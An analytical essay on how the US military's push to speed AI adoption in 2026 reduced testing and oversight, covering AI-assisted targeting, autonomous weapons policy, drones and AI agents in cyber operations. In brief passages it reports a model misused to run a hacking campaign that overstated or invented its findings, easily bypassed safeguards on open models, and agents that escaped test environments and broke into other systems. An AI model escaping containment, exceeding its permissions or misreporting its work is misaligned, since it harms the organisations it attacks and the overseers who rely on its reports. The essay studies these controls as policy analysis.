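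The auditors found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with unrecorded faults. Military Times notes that the auditors did not find a weapon that had done so. They also relied heavily on interviews with the testers, who have an interest in a bigger office. Still, a year without such a case is too short to be reassuring, since a weapon that was not tested rigorously in 2025 may not see combat until the 2030s.

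It will also be harder for outsiders to notice. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, and Warren and Norcross have asked for them back. The Pentagon defends the staff cuts by saying they save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Congress had told the office to report, within 60 days of a spending law, on how the cuts affected testing, but the office hadn't done so by May. Outsiders now have less information for comparing failure rates before and after the cuts.

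### A month to deploy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on January 9. In it, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. He listed "blockers" to eliminate, including data restrictions, contracting, hiring, testing and evaluation, and authorizations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it can run on a military network). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which he said of such blockers, "we are blowing up these barriers."

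A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. It can also pass other obstacles up to more senior officials for a quick decision. But it can't excuse a major weapon from the operational testing that the law requires, or set aside the binding AI requirements in the 2026 defence act. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* sets those AI requirements alongside Hegseth's demand for speed.

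That leaves a lot within the board's reach, because the Pentagon wrote many of its own rules about software. The statute that governs the testing office also doesn't mention the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes and urgent equipment. In February 2026 the office was watching only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, and its staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid tests. The board may have used its powers only on pointless paperwork, but outsiders can't check because the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the board's decisions.

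Hegseth also shifted the burden of justification onto those who withhold data or don't use AI. An office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief AI office must explain why within seven days. Exercises that don't meaningfully use AI face a funding review. This gives officers a budgetary reason to use tools they think aren't ready, which weakens the protection that comes from users refusing them.

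The strictest deadline is for new models. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. His argument is reasonable, since an old model has faults too and a newer one may have fewer. But the 30 days have to cover security approval and installation as well as testing. In the earlier invented example, a full month of testing removed only two of a tool's ten faults.

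The strategy also includes seven "pace-setting projects". One is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another is to give leading AI models to all three million department personnel. Officials must report monthly on how fast the projects deploy, and must measure how much people use AI tools and how the tools affect missions. Hegseth didn't ask them to count failures. Some failures will show up as poor results on missions, but a project could meet its speed targets while others go unrecorded.

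Each project was due to give its first demonstration by July. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed that deadline and by mid-August had not commented on the projects' progress. Some work may have gone ahead in secret. If the projects were late, either the board had not removed what was delaying them, or removing it was not enough. That would fit Rosen's view that orders from the top change what a military buys sooner than how it works.

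### The president's memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced an earlier memorandum on AI and national security. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption means making the most advanced models available "without delay" and removing unnecessary barriers. Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI where possible. Assurance means making sure, through testing, that the systems are reliable and controllable. Accountability means that commanders are responsible for lawful use.

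The memorandum also adds friction. Trump gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and he called for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. He also ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That rule could stop a bad update from reaching every unit overnight, but it could also delay a repair.

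Suppliers have lost some power to refuse military uses of their AI. Under the January strategy, new AI contracts must allow "any lawful use", and Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A supplier often knows a model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, so its refusal can be a useful warning. But a military can't depend on software that a company might switch off during a battle, and a company's objections may have nothing to do with whether the software works.

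Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. This is slightly unfair, because Trump did say who must write the testing methods, though not who must carry out the tests or how to pay for them. The timing supports their complaint better, because the testing methods were due in early October, almost nine months after Hegseth set the 30-day rule. For most of 2026, officials therefore had a deadline for deploying new models but no common method for testing them.

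### The rule on autonomous weapons

Trump also gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. The update was due in early September. There is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has issued it, so it is still unknown whether the update loosens or tightens these requirements.

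The definitions may matter as much as the rules. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its terms. A missile that chooses its own target is an obvious candidate for senior review, but a program that recommends targets to a person generally isn't, even if that person accepts nearly every recommendation. If the new directive keeps that boundary, the Pentagon could follow the directive strictly and still have no special review for the tools that influence the most strikes.

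### A command for drones

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, attributes the decision to an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology. The command would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts and have some of the powers of an armed service. In principle, it could avoid Replicator's problem of having to buy drones through the existing services.

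The Autonomous Warfare Command is still mostly a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials have approved its mission, intend to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Creating it requires Congress to pass a law. The officials in charge say that if Congress doesn't, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

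They also planned to direct the services to create career fields for robotics. Rosen would probably consider this the most important part, because it gives younger officers a way to win promotion through the new technology. It could also help safety, since people who spend a career with drones will learn how they fail. But it would give those people a career stake in drones doing well, like the one the Army's aviators had in the pairing of Apache helicopters and Shadow drones.

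### Maven over Iran

The largest known use of military AI was in the war that began on February 28, 2026. American forces used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, through Palantir's version of Maven. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the system helped generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the opening pace of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The total came to 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven for the claim that the program has since raised the possible rate to 5,000 targets a day.

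A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each may have received more time than that, because many people work at once and planners prepare lists before a war starts. The rates also don't measure how often the targets were wrong. To find out whether faster targeting was less careful, researchers would need to compare the share of strikes that hit the wrong place in this campaign with the share in slower campaigns against similar targets, and nobody has published those figures.

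The campaign also isn't a clean test of Hegseth's strategy, because he had signed it only seven weeks earlier. Maven had been in use for years and had come through a sanctioned programme with senior backing, so most of the decisions that made it central to the war came before the Barrier Removal Board existed.

One of the American strikes hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that it killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

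Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month. Both companies have an interest in the answer, and Palantir's statement is weak reassurance while the Pentagon has not released the evidence.

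Outdated intelligence has led to terrible mistakes without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and officials blamed old maps. AI could make such mistakes more likely if it turns old records into a polished list of targets faster than analysts can check how old the records are. It could also reduce the risk if someone uses it to search for signs that a building has changed. The reports about Minab don't establish which of these happened, or whether Maven recommended the school at all.

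The public evidence does not establish that faster adoption caused the strike. To show that it did, investigators would need evidence that someone skipped or shortened a check that would have caught the error. If superiors ignored analysts' warnings, a longer approval process for Maven years earlier would probably have made no difference. If analysts had too many targets to examine, the speed of the campaign would be a better explanation, and testing Maven under a realistic workload might have revealed the problem.

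### Why Ukraine can approve a drone in two weeks

Ukraine has removed more friction than the United States, at least for drones. Approving an unmanned system used to take one or two years and can now take as little as two weeks. Brave1, a government-backed group that supports defence companies, invites foreign firms to try their products at the front. Sullivan quotes its head telling them that "there's no need to wait months for testing permits."

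The drones' low price makes this easier to accept. A bad batch of 500 drones at $1,000 each wastes $500,000, the price of five Switchblades. Units expect to lose most of their small drones anyway, and a drone that loses its signal will often crash in a field. The operator sees the failure at once and can tell the manufacturer, who may have a better version ready within weeks. Each drone carries a small warhead and attacks one target, so a single failure can do only limited damage.

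A long approval process would also test drones against outdated jamming, because Russian forces keep changing their methods. If they learn to defeat a typical design in six months, a year-long process will approve only drones that no longer work. Under those conditions, the front is the most realistic place to test, and two weeks of checking that a drone won't explode in its operator's hands may be most of the testing worth doing beforehand.

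Sullivan objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians are the ones harmed when a foreign company's product fails. This is a serious objection to testing products at the front, particularly weapons that choose their own targets near villages. But many of the same people are also in danger if better drones arrive late. A foreign company gains from the tests without sharing the danger, so it has less reason than a Ukrainian unit to hold back a doubtful product.

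Few of these conditions apply to software that recommends targets. Units keep using the same software, a single fault can affect thousands of strikes, and the operator may never see the mistake. An expensive air defence system is also a poor candidate for two-week approval, because it might shoot down a friendly aircraft, and a country has too few of these systems to lose one to a preventable fault. Ukraine's experience supports fast approval for cheap, disposable equipment whose failures are easy to see, but it gives little support to a single 30-day rule for every kind of AI model.

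### The case for speed

Even critics of the American measures agree with removing many of the old rules. Kane and Chaudhry call their removal "long overdue". The Pentagon designed much of its testing for equipment that stays the same for decades, and an approval that takes a year makes little sense for software that changes every month. In December 2025 GAO found that the department's testing policies often failed to reflect good practice, such as involving testers early in a project, and made 13 recommendations. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren, by August 2026 the department had cut the testing office but had acted on none of the recommendations.

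Plumb and Horowitz (2025) focus on competition with China in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* Both are former officials at the Pentagon, where Plumb ran the AI office. They expect China to subsidize its own companies, steal technology and spread AI through its forces, and they think the side that adopts AI more widely will win. They cite a programme to connect the military's command centres, in which operators worked directly with engineers. It produced a basic working version in eighteen months and was deployed worldwide six months later.

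They call the choice between speed and responsible use a false dichotomy, because the Pentagon already has human oversight and rules that guard against catastrophe. The command-centre programme partly supports this view, since working closely with operators can find faults and save time. But Plumb's old office led the programme, and they give no figures for how often the tools were wrong. They also wrote in August 2025, before Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the blockers. They were therefore defending speed within rules that he has since told officials to loosen.

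Hegseth argues that removing barriers can save lives. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. He meant that the Pentagon should accept a greater chance of buying something flawed so that troops are less likely to face an enemy without it. This can be right, as it was when troops in Iraq waited years for mine-resistant vehicles. It is also a good argument for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) covers his move to shorten the lengthy approvals for those weapons.

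But buying something flawed can increase operational risk too, as it did when marines' M16s jammed. Hegseth's trade works when the tool is much better than what troops already have and its faults are tolerable, and finding that out usually takes some testing. His list of blockers includes testing, one of the few kinds of friction that can screen out bad AI, alongside slow hiring, which screens out very little of it.

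The Army is trying to save time without removing any security checks. In October 2026 it launched Project Gatekeeper to speed up security approval for companies' software, and it plans to use advanced AI models in the testing, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). If the models find real weaknesses faster than people do, the Army could shorten queues and improve screening at the same time.

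### What racing does to testing

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) worried that leaders who believe they are in an AI race with rivals will shorten testing to deploy first. Their rivals then see them hurrying and do the same, and both sides end up with less reliable weapons and perhaps no advantage. He didn't think countries were in an arms race over AI in the strict sense, because they weren't spending enough. One estimate put AI research at about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020.

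Militaries normally want safe equipment, but they accept accidents as part of the job. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. An organization used to such losses may tolerate a risky new system for longer than an airline would. Scharre adds that leaders often can't weigh the risk properly, because nobody knows a new technology's accident rate until people have tested or used it.

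His best example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. A rotor can lose lift if the aircraft descends too fast into its own downwash. The programme had planned 103 tests of this effect but, under schedule pressure, ran 33. In April 2000, the effect caused an Osprey crash that killed 19 people.

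The missing tests covered the danger that caused the crash, so this case is stronger evidence for testing than most cases of haste. It is weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline and no foreign military was about to field a better aircraft than the Osprey. Deadlines seem able to shorten testing whatever their source. Hegseth's strategy sets many deadlines, and his AI office must also rank projects partly by speed.

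Scharre concludes that a slow bureaucracy does not protect against poor testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before its first test flight, which the department's head of acquisition later called "acquisition malpractice". Delays can even make testing worse if managers try to recover the lost time by cutting trials at the end.

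### Does skipping tests speed up adoption?

Kane and Chaudhry share Hegseth's goal of wider adoption but argue that removing rules is not enough to achieve it. Removing rules lets an office install a model, but people throughout a large military will rely on it only if someone has established what it does well and where it fails. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its testing facilities, staff or legal capacity to match. Without that expansion, they expect AI to stay confined to a few enthusiastic offices.

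Part of their reasoning is technical. Older military AI did one job and stayed fixed, so users could learn most of what they needed to know from a thorough trial before deployment. A generative model does many jobs and changes often, so someone has to keep testing it in each important use. They also cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but repeated testing is needed regardless.

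The other part of their argument is that operators will learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped its failures, so skipping tests can delay adoption. The Army's loss of Patriot in the middle of the Iraq invasion is a good example, and the navy captain who put off an AI update during combat may be another.

They also warn that fluent, precise recommendations make operators trust a model too much. This seems to conflict with the claim that operators will stop using it. Operators can trust a model too much and later abandon it, as in the cycle Horowitz describes, but only if people find out about its failures. A planner will notice an invented supply figure when the trucks don't arrive, but people may never learn that a target was wrong.

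## Is there less friction in cyber operations?

Most scholars who have studied military cyber forces describe organizations that struggle for years before they can do much. Organizational friction may therefore protect people in cyber operations too, but it should protect them less than almost anywhere else, because an AI agent needs no factory or runway and a military can copy it onto another computer in minutes. AI agents can also now supply part of what those organizations lacked.

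### A drone and an agent

The table compares a large armed drone, such as the American Reaper, with an AI agent that a military sends into an enemy's network.

| Step | Large armed drone | AI agent for cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | A factory builds each aircraft, sensor and missile | Staff copy the software and pay for computing power |
| Basing | Crews need a runway within range, fuel, mechanics and often a host country's permission | The agent can run on servers almost anywhere, though hiding where it comes from takes more work |
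| Operator training | Crews train for a year or more | A human expert needs years, but someone supervising a capable agent may need much less |
| Testing | Crews fly and fire on a range | Testers need a realistic copy of the target's network |
| Doctrine | Decades of guidance on air strikes apply | Existing guidance mostly assumes human operators |
| Legal approval | Lawyers review the weapon, and commanders approve strikes | Lawyers review the plan, and senior officials may have to approve it |
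| Access to the target | The drone has to fly within range and survive | The agent has to find a way into a particular network and stay unnoticed |

The difference would be smaller for a $1,000 drone in Ukraine, which a soldier can launch from a field. Compared with a Reaper, the agent avoids the most friction in manufacture and basing. Those steps delay safe and dangerous drones alike, so skipping them removes little screening, although it allows many more deployments.

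Gaining access to a target is often harder in cyber operations than in conventional ones. A missile that can destroy one truck can usually destroy the next, but a way into one network may not work on another and can stop working when the owner updates the software. Much of the argument that cyber operations are difficult is about gaining access and the people needed to do it.

### Why states struggle to build cyber forces

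More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, but relatively few have carried out disruptive operations. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Max Smeets (2022) summarizes the explanation from his book *No Shortcuts*: a cyber force needs people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and a working organization.

Smeets thinks people matter most, and not only hackers. A cyber force also needs people to test and maintain its tools, understand the target organization's language and habits, choose targets that serve a political purpose, and check that the plan is legal. He thinks a force that knows its target well can often manage without secret software flaws, even though these get most of the attention.

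Testing is especially hard because the attacker doesn't own the target system. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says the attackers rebuilt part of the plant with centrifuges from Libya so they could test the software repeatedly.

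He also compares indiscriminate cyber attacks to stealing a handbag from some parked car on a dark street, which anyone with a hammer can do. Hitting one target at a set time without harming anyone else is harder, like stealing a particular handbag from a moving car at two in the afternoon, which takes planning, information and probably a team. An American University review of *No Shortcuts* adds that states with strong legal constraints tend to choose the harder kind of attack, which requires detailed knowledge of the target and tools built for it.

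Legal constraints can also leave a force inexperienced. According to Smeets, the German and Dutch commands need a parliamentary mandate and can't operate in peacetime, so their staff practise mainly on simulated networks. Requiring a mandate can stop a reckless operation, but if parliament approves an operation, the staff who carry it out may never have done a real one before.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Rebecca Slayton questioned the common belief that attackers have the advantage online and estimated what Stuxnet cost each side. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, reports that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set back the nuclear programme by less than three months. Most of the cost on both sides was for skilled labour rather than technology. The attackers needed people who understood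 enrichment as well as computers, and much of what engineers know about running an enrichment plant is not written down.

In terms of adoption-capacity theory, cyber operations have been fairly inexpensive but have demanded a lot of the organizations running them. Much of the difficulty was a shortage of skill, like the US Army's shortage of electricians before the First World War. The shortage of cyber skill limited the number of attacks but did not make any particular attack safer. Testing on a replica and legal review, by contrast, could change or stop a dangerous plan.

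### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber attackers face a trade-off among speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches. Control is how much power the attackers have over the target system and the consequences of interfering with it. Improving one tends to worsen the others. For example, attackers who hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes, and those who target more systems are more likely to be caught.

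He tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russian state hackers.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | How far the attackers kept control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted computers for up to 20 hours | Staff restored the system from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Engineers restored power within 6 hours |
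| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power to part of Kyiv, with software capable of lasting damage | A basic error prevented the damage, and power returned in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine and cost about 0.5 percent of its GDP | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Hit about 200 targets | It caused no significant collateral damage |

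NotPetya and BadRabbit are the most useful pair of cases for testing the safety hypothesis. The same group built both, largely from the same code, but spent twice as long on BadRabbit, made its damage reversible and stopped it from spreading by itself. The pair comes unusually close to a comparison of similar systems with different amounts of preparation, and BadRabbit did far less unintended harm. The extra months helped because the hackers used them to change the design. In Maschmeyer's judgement, those changes also made the attack nearly useless to Russia.

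The timings for the power grid are weaker evidence than they look. The 31 months for the 2016 attack include the 19 months the group spent on the 2015 attack, so the additional work took only 12. The hackers still made a basic mistake after all that preparation. Five operations in one conflict can't establish a general law, although Maschmeyer chose Ukraine because he expected Russia's many advantages there to make the trade-off mild.

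Healey (2022) objected that this theory's conclusion that cyber operations have limited use doesn't account for several factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that operations relying on secret access always involve the trade-off and become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

Timothy Neslony (2026) offers a more practical challenge in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is*. Neslony, a retiring Air Force officer with more than 20 years in offensive cyber operations, thinks the trade-off describes how US Cyber Command has worked but isn't "a law of physics." The command inherited the habits of the National Security Agency, where spies might work on one target for years. It has about 6,200 people in 135 teams, but by his account only dozens of those people can build and adapt tools during an operation. When a ready-made tool doesn't fit the target,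 everyone else must wait for them.

Neslony wants cyber teams to be able to help within 30 minutes, for instance by locating a hostage before her captors move her. That is a good reason to remove delay, but it doesn't refute Maschmeyer's theory, which allows an operation to be both fast and well controlled if its effects are small. Finding someone's location has little effect on the system that reveals it. To refute the theory, Neslony would need an example of an operation that was fast, destructive and precise. He says the best operators consistently achieve all three, but their work is secret, so this is hard for outsiders to judge.

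### What AI agents supply

Neslony's main remedy for the shortage is automation. Elite operators would put their methods into AI agents, and less experienced people would use those agents for reconnaissance and other slow parts of an operation. A cyber force could copy its scarcest skill instead of spending years recruiting and training more experts. A state with no such experts could start with a commercial model that already has much of the skill.

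In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that the company had found and stopped hackers who were misusing its model Claude. The hackers had targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

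If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller. Anthropic said that only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded and that Claude sometimes overstated or invented its findings, so the hackers had to check them. Spies who try 30 organizations can tolerate many failures, but the makers of Stuxnet couldn't, because one visible mistake might have exposed the whole operation.

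The hackers also avoided nearly everything that slows a military buyer. They used a foreign company's product for a purpose the company forbade, with no contract or negotiations over terms. The company's monitoring ended the campaign, but it wouldn't have covered a model running on the hackers' own computers. Open models, which anyone can download, are therefore important here. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI put open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months in 2025. It cautioned that this estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models have made since.

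Closed models have kept improving. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, compared that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tasks, each model had to carry out a whole attack, including planning it and recovering when a step failed. The average success rate rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

The computing is also getting cheaper. Open models that match older closed ones cost much less to run, according to The Decoder, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. But a real operation still needs the other things on Smeets's list, such as intelligence about the target, hidden infrastructure and legal advice.

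Simulated attacks can also be easier than real ones. AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole attack without human help on simulated networks called cyber ranges. It acknowledges that these networks have no active defenders, that they lack the defensive tools of a well-protected network, and that models aren't penalised for setting off alerts. Success under these conditions is good evidence that agents can do the skilled labour of breaking in, but much weaker evidence that they can stay hidden from a competent defender or keep an attack's effects under control, which Russian hackers failed to do with NotPetya.

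Some highly specialized expertise may still be scarce. When Irregular tested the two OpenAI models on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". An agent also can't look up knowledge that a plant's engineers never wrote down, so Slayton's point about physical damage probably still holds for a target like Natanz, the Iranian enrichment site.

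Smeets said in his interview that cyber operations would become qualitatively different once cyber commands regularly used AI that could do a mid-level engineer's work and had the infrastructure to test what it produced. The engineering skill now seems to be available. A faithful copy of an enemy's network for testing is still hard to get, but a command in a hurry could do without one. Finding and training skilled people used to take months, which also gave officials time to test and review an operation. With agents, officials will have to set that time aside deliberately.

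### Who has to approve

Even a force with unlimited skilled labour may have to wait for permission. In October 2012, President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, which required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or harm to foreign relations. The directive was secret until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked it in 2013.

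In August 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which allowed the president to delegate many of these decisions to the defence secretary. The government kept the text classified, so outsiders know its conditions mainly from what officials have said. According to press reports in 2022, a Biden administration review left most of the delegated authority in place.

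Operations appear to have become more frequent after 2018, but nobody outside the government can say by how much. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, told the Senate in 2021 that his forces had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. Without a similar count from before 2018, that number can't show how much the new rule changed. According to the Cato Institute, the command had also adopted a more aggressive strategy of "persistent action" in April 2018. Trump signed the memorandum four months later, so some of the increase might have happened even under the old rule.

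Delegating approval to the defence secretary evidently didn't make it fast enough for operators. In May 2026 Neslony still complained that senior officials far from the action had to approve too much. He proposes copying the system for air strikes, in which headquarters sets the rules beforehand and a trained controller with the troops makes decisions within those rules.

That would suit operations with small and predictable effects, such as locating a phone. It would be much riskier for software that could spread, because an approving officer can estimate the blast of a bomb far better than the spread of malware like NotPetya. Neslony accepts that some operations should still go to a higher headquarters.

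AI agents make it harder to decide what an approval should cover. An official who authorizes an operation by a human team can expect its members to ask again when something unexpected happens, but an agent may carry on under the same authorization. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) predicts that larger decisions in cyber conflict will remain slower than the technology as long as people want to control their agents. The pace will then depend heavily on how much a government is willing to delegate, and one that trusts its agents too early could move very quickly.

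### Adding friction on purpose

The US Army is trying to delegate to AI agents gradually. In April 2026 its cyber command set up Task Force Lexington, initially about a dozen people under a colonel, to build agents for narrow jobs in cyber operations. By October it had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

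The agents train in a sandbox, an environment where their mistakes can't reach real systems. People check their work and retrain them before letting them work in the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says the command treats each agent "just like a human operator" and starts it with very limited permissions. The limits are based on experience running and defending networks, and his staff loosen them as the agents improve.

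Earlier military programmes often lacked this kind of screening. The people who find a fault can retrain the agent or refuse to give it more freedom. The screening also hasn't taken long, since the agents reached the Army's network within six months of the task force's creation. So an institution can add useful friction without years of delay.

Eubank said on October 12 that none of the agents "have strayed to this point." This is encouraging, particularly after AI companies disclosed that their own agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. But he is reporting on his own command, and he didn't say how many tasks the agents had done or what would count as straying. If they had done 300 independent tasks and the true rate of straying were one task in a hundred, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases.

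The clean record also comes from agents under tight limits. It is weaker evidence of what they will do as the limits loosen, so people need to keep checking at each new level of permission. An agent can change in ways that a human operator doesn't. If the Army replaces the underlying model, the old agent's record doesn't justify giving the new one the same permissions, even if it has the same job. Hegseth's goal of deploying new models within 30 days could make such replacements frequent.

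Project Griffin is a separate Army pilot for agents that would read data from network sensors and act against intruders. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) lists some of its requirements. The system must keep a complete record of its actions. Administrators must be able to adjust how confident it has to be before it acts, use a switch to stop pending actions within seconds, and reverse commands. More than 100 companies made submissions, and by October the Army had chosen two. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, acknowledges unsettled legal and policy questions about agents acting autonomously.

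These controls work while the agent is running, so they can limit harm from faults that testers missed. But reversing a command doesn't always reverse its consequences. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, gave the example of an infantryman in a firefight who loses his radio link because an agent changed a setting. He could be hurt or killed even if the link is restored a minute later.

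Stanton therefore won't allow an agent onto his network unless its operators know what it is doing, according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026). He suggests testing an agent's changes on a digital copy of the network first. He understands the danger and has the power to refuse, which makes him a better check than a committee that sees only paperwork. But his requirement will become harder to meet if agents act faster than operators can follow.

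### Why bureaucracy slows defenders more

Stanton is cautious about agents, but he also complains about delay. He says the Pentagon has postponed upkeep of its networks for three decades, and that the number of previously unknown software flaws has risen tenfold with AI. In this case friction creates danger, because each postponed update leaves a known weakness that an attacker can use.

Lohn gives several reasons why bureaucracy tends to slow defenders more than attackers. A defender may need approval to buy a tool, hire a specialist or erase an infected computer. Putting a new tool on a classified network requires security approval from the network's owner, but an intruder can bring in tools without asking. Defenders also have to keep their systems working. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded flights. Accidents like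 this make administrators wary of installing updates immediately. An attacker whose software crashes can often try another target.

An invented example shows how faster AI can turn this difference into a disadvantage. Suppose a company announces a flaw in its software, and attackers need 40 days to exploit it. Defenders need 10 days of technical work to prepare and test the fix, plus 20 days to get approvals and wait for a convenient time to restart the system. They finish after 30 days, 10 days ahead of the attackers.

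Now suppose AI makes everyone's technical work ten times faster but doesn't speed up approvals. The attackers need 4 days and the defenders need 21, so the system is exposed for 17 days. Both sides got the same improvement in technology, but only the defenders had a long wait that AI didn't shorten. To finish first, they would have to cut that wait from 20 days to fewer than 3.

Real delays can be much longer. Smeets reported in 2022 that software suppliers took an average of 150 days to fix flaws in industrial control systems. Sometimes defenders don't act at all. According to Maschmeyer, every company affected by the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid had discovered the intruders months earlier, and none of them reported the intrusion or acted on it. Better detection would therefore not have helped them much.

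Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, describe a related gap inside governments, which they call speed asymmetry. An employee can start using a new AI tool in minutes, while the rules for it take months or years. Budget cycles, procurement and staffing rules then slow the security teams that deal with the consequences. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how much harm the gap causes, but it fits Kreps's concern about soldiers who use unapproved chatbots while they wait for official ones.

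The defenders' disadvantage depends on the attacker. A democracy's cyber command has its own lawyers, mandates and approvals, so bureaucracy may slow it as much as it slows the defenders of the networks it attacks. The disadvantage is greatest when a government agency or a hospital faces criminals, or a state that worries little about collateral damage. AI agents could increase it, because those attackers can immediately use the cheap expertise that agents provide.

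Organization also gives defenders some of their strengths. They have full access to their own systems and can search them continuously. Slayton argues that most failures of cyber defence have been failures of management, and Neslony describes one that the military could correct. The services usually assign their newest people to defence, which he considers the hardest job, because mistakes there seem to carry the least operational risk. AI could also help defenders more than attackers in some tasks. Lohn thinks defenders have more room to improve at installing patches, since attackers are already fast.

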